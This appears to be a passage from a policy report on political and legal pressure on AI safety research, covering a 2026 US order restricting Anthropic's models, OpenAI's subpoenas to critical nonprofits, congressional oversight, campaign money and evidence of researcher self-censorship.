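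The government was also worried because, according to the White House, Anthropic had earlier given a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. The White House said officials had threatened export controls at the time. In *They screwed us*, Axios cites an unnamed source close to Anthropic who said that the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had withdrawn the company's access without needing to be threatened.

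Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any jailbreak. Security experts later made a similar point in an open letter to the administration.

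The way the dispute ended supports the government's claim that it had a real security concern. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and proposed changes. CAISI and the National Security Agency judged these inadequate, so Anthropic made further changes, and the government allowed the models back on 1 July. This account comes from an unnamed American official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, but it describes technical demands that Anthropic could meet, and the restrictions ended once Anthropic had met them.

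Officials' comments also suggest that personal irritation made the response harsher. One complained that Anthropic had "screwed us", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the remedy might be a change of attitude. A White House official said the fight with the Pentagon was completely unrelated. Most likely, officials were genuinely concerned about a flaw of disputed importance and responded more severely because the two sides already distrusted each other.

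Unlike the Pentagon's designation, the June order changed what some researchers could lawfully study. Alignment researchers at Anthropic who were foreign nationals lost the right to use the company's two newest models. Anthropic has not said how many safety staff this affected or which experiments they had to stop. American export rules do not usually treat permanent residents as foreign, so the order may have affected far fewer staff than were born abroad. It shows that the government can use an ordinary trade power to cut off, overnight, a researcher's access to the system she is testing.

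### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI used subpoenas to demand documents from nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, an AI safety advocacy group that had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had helped draft SB 53.

In early August OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Calvin says a sheriff's deputy came to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The request covered Encode's funding and contacts with Musk, and Calvin's communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. He called this an attempt to intimidate critics and imply that Musk was behind them all.

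Tyler Johnston received a nearly identical demand. He runs The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had questioned OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. He said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him if it had asked. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits.

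OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a different account in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He said the company wanted to find out whether competitors had ties to groups that sided with Musk, that using a sheriff to serve subpoenas was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not sued Encode or Calvin. He also denied that the company had opposed SB 53, saying it had only suggested ways to align the bill with other standards.

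OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether the rich rival suing it was paying for briefs against it, but its request about SB 53 went well beyond that. Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of OpenAI, makes this distinction in *OpenAI #15* and says a judge had admonished the company over how far its requests went. The breadth of the SB 53 request is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to know more than who funded its critics, though it doesn't prove that the company meant to frighten them.

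Encode's bill became law in September 2025 despite the subpoenas. The following month, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's restructuring, which the nonprofits had opposed. The subpoenas did cause the nonprofits practical problems. Encode had three staff and found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of news reports about its subpoena, *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports.

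Calvin and Johnston are the clearest examples of pressure on named individuals, but they are advocates, not safety researchers. The subpoenas could still affect researchers, because they covered the nonprofits' communications with former OpenAI employees. If a former member of OpenAI's safety staff had messaged Encode privately, OpenAI's lawyers could have obtained those messages.

### Letters from Congress and threats to grants

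In December 2023, leaders of both parties on the House science committee wrote to NIST about its plan to fund outside AI safety research. They asked how NIST would choose the recipients and whether others could compete. They also said that AI safety findings often relied on the field's own earlier work and had not faced enough outside criticism. Press reports identified the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with large grants from Open Philanthropy, as a likely recipient.

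The letter was a fair use of oversight because the committee asked about public money and did not demand any particular finding. It could still make a NIST official wary of a well-qualified applicant who depended on the same donor.

In November 2024, Senator Cruz wrote to the attorney general to ask whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, should have registered as a foreign agent because of its work on American policy. Failure to register can be a crime, so the suggestion alone may make American partners cautious. No enforcement action appears to have followed.

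The federal government has also cancelled research grants on a large scale. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began ending awards that it said no longer matched its priorities. It named diversity and misinformation among the subjects affected, but not AI safety. Much of the AI safety research outside companies relies on private donors, which protects it from such cuts but also makes it easy for people who dislike the research to target a donor's reputation.

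### Campaign money

Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light national rules on AI and opposes a patchwork of state laws, started in August 2025. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections but may not coordinate its spending with a candidate. Leading the Future's backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The group said it raised $125 million in 2025 and had $70 million at the end of the year.

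Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and works with affiliated super PACs, is on the other side. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, about two weeks before Trump's order. That is less than a sixth of what Leading the Future said it had raised, but it is one donor's gift, not the group's total. Both figures date from before most of the spending on the November 2026 elections.

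Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. This kind of pressure affects researchers only indirectly. A specialist who helps write a safety bill risks little herself, but the politician she needs as a sponsor may decide the bill is not worth facing millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

### Legislators who want to hear from researchers

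Politicians have also given researchers a chance to speak publicly. In September 2024 a Senate subcommittee heard from William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Saunders said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him and hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. The "Right to Warn" letter, published three months earlier, had lacked such specific evidence.

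Legislators became more interested after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, and they sought out researchers and former employees as witnesses. In October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman and asked him to protect whistleblowers, which was the dismissed OpenAI researchers' main concern.

An invitation to testify gives a researcher public attention that a company finds hard to ignore. It can also associate her with one political party, which is a risk when the administration has already described Anthropic in partisan terms. Former employees can accept more easily than current ones, so legislators will tend to hear from people whose inside knowledge is becoming outdated.

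### Whether researchers have changed what they do

Direct evidence of political pressure on researchers outside government is scarce. The June order is the best-documented government action that changed researchers' access to their subject, and it lasted about three weeks. Officials, not researchers, dropped the words "AI safety" from NIST's 2025 agreement with its research partners. No named researcher appears to have said that political pressure made them abandon an AI safety topic or reword a paper.

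The dispute with the Pentagon led at least one person to resign. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, left in March after the company made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. She objected to the deal, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. She was not on the safety staff, and nobody had pressured her to leave.

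Some people became more outspoken. Workers at OpenAI and Google publicly supported Anthropic's position in February, although their employers also had military contracts to protect. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the subpoenas at what he called "possibly a risk to my whole career". He kept his job for some months afterwards, and no public evidence links his later departure to the remark.

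Evidence that researchers have changed countries is also weak. In a March 2025 poll by the journal Nature, three-quarters of the roughly 1,600 scientists who replied said they were considering leaving the United States. The respondents volunteered and came from all fields, and many people who consider emigrating never do. There is no comparable survey of AI safety researchers, and no well-documented case of an AI safety researcher emigrating because of American political pressure.

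Health research is a better guide to what may be going unseen. In 2003, critics inside and outside Congress attacked a list of National Institutes of Health grants, many for work on sexual behaviour and drug use. The agency defended every grant and withdrew none. Joanna Kempner later interviewed 30 of the scientists and surveyed 82. In *The Chilling Effect* (2008), she reports that about half had started removing potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and a quarter had dropped whole topics. Four had moved to more secure jobs. About a tenth said the attacks had strengthened their commitment to the research.

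Those scientists relied on the agency whose grants were under attack, so AI safety researchers with private funding may react less strongly. But hardly any of the changes Kempner found would have been visible if she had not asked, because omitting a word from an application or deciding not to propose an experiment leaves no public trace. The lack of known cases in AI safety is therefore weak evidence that researchers there have not censored themselves.
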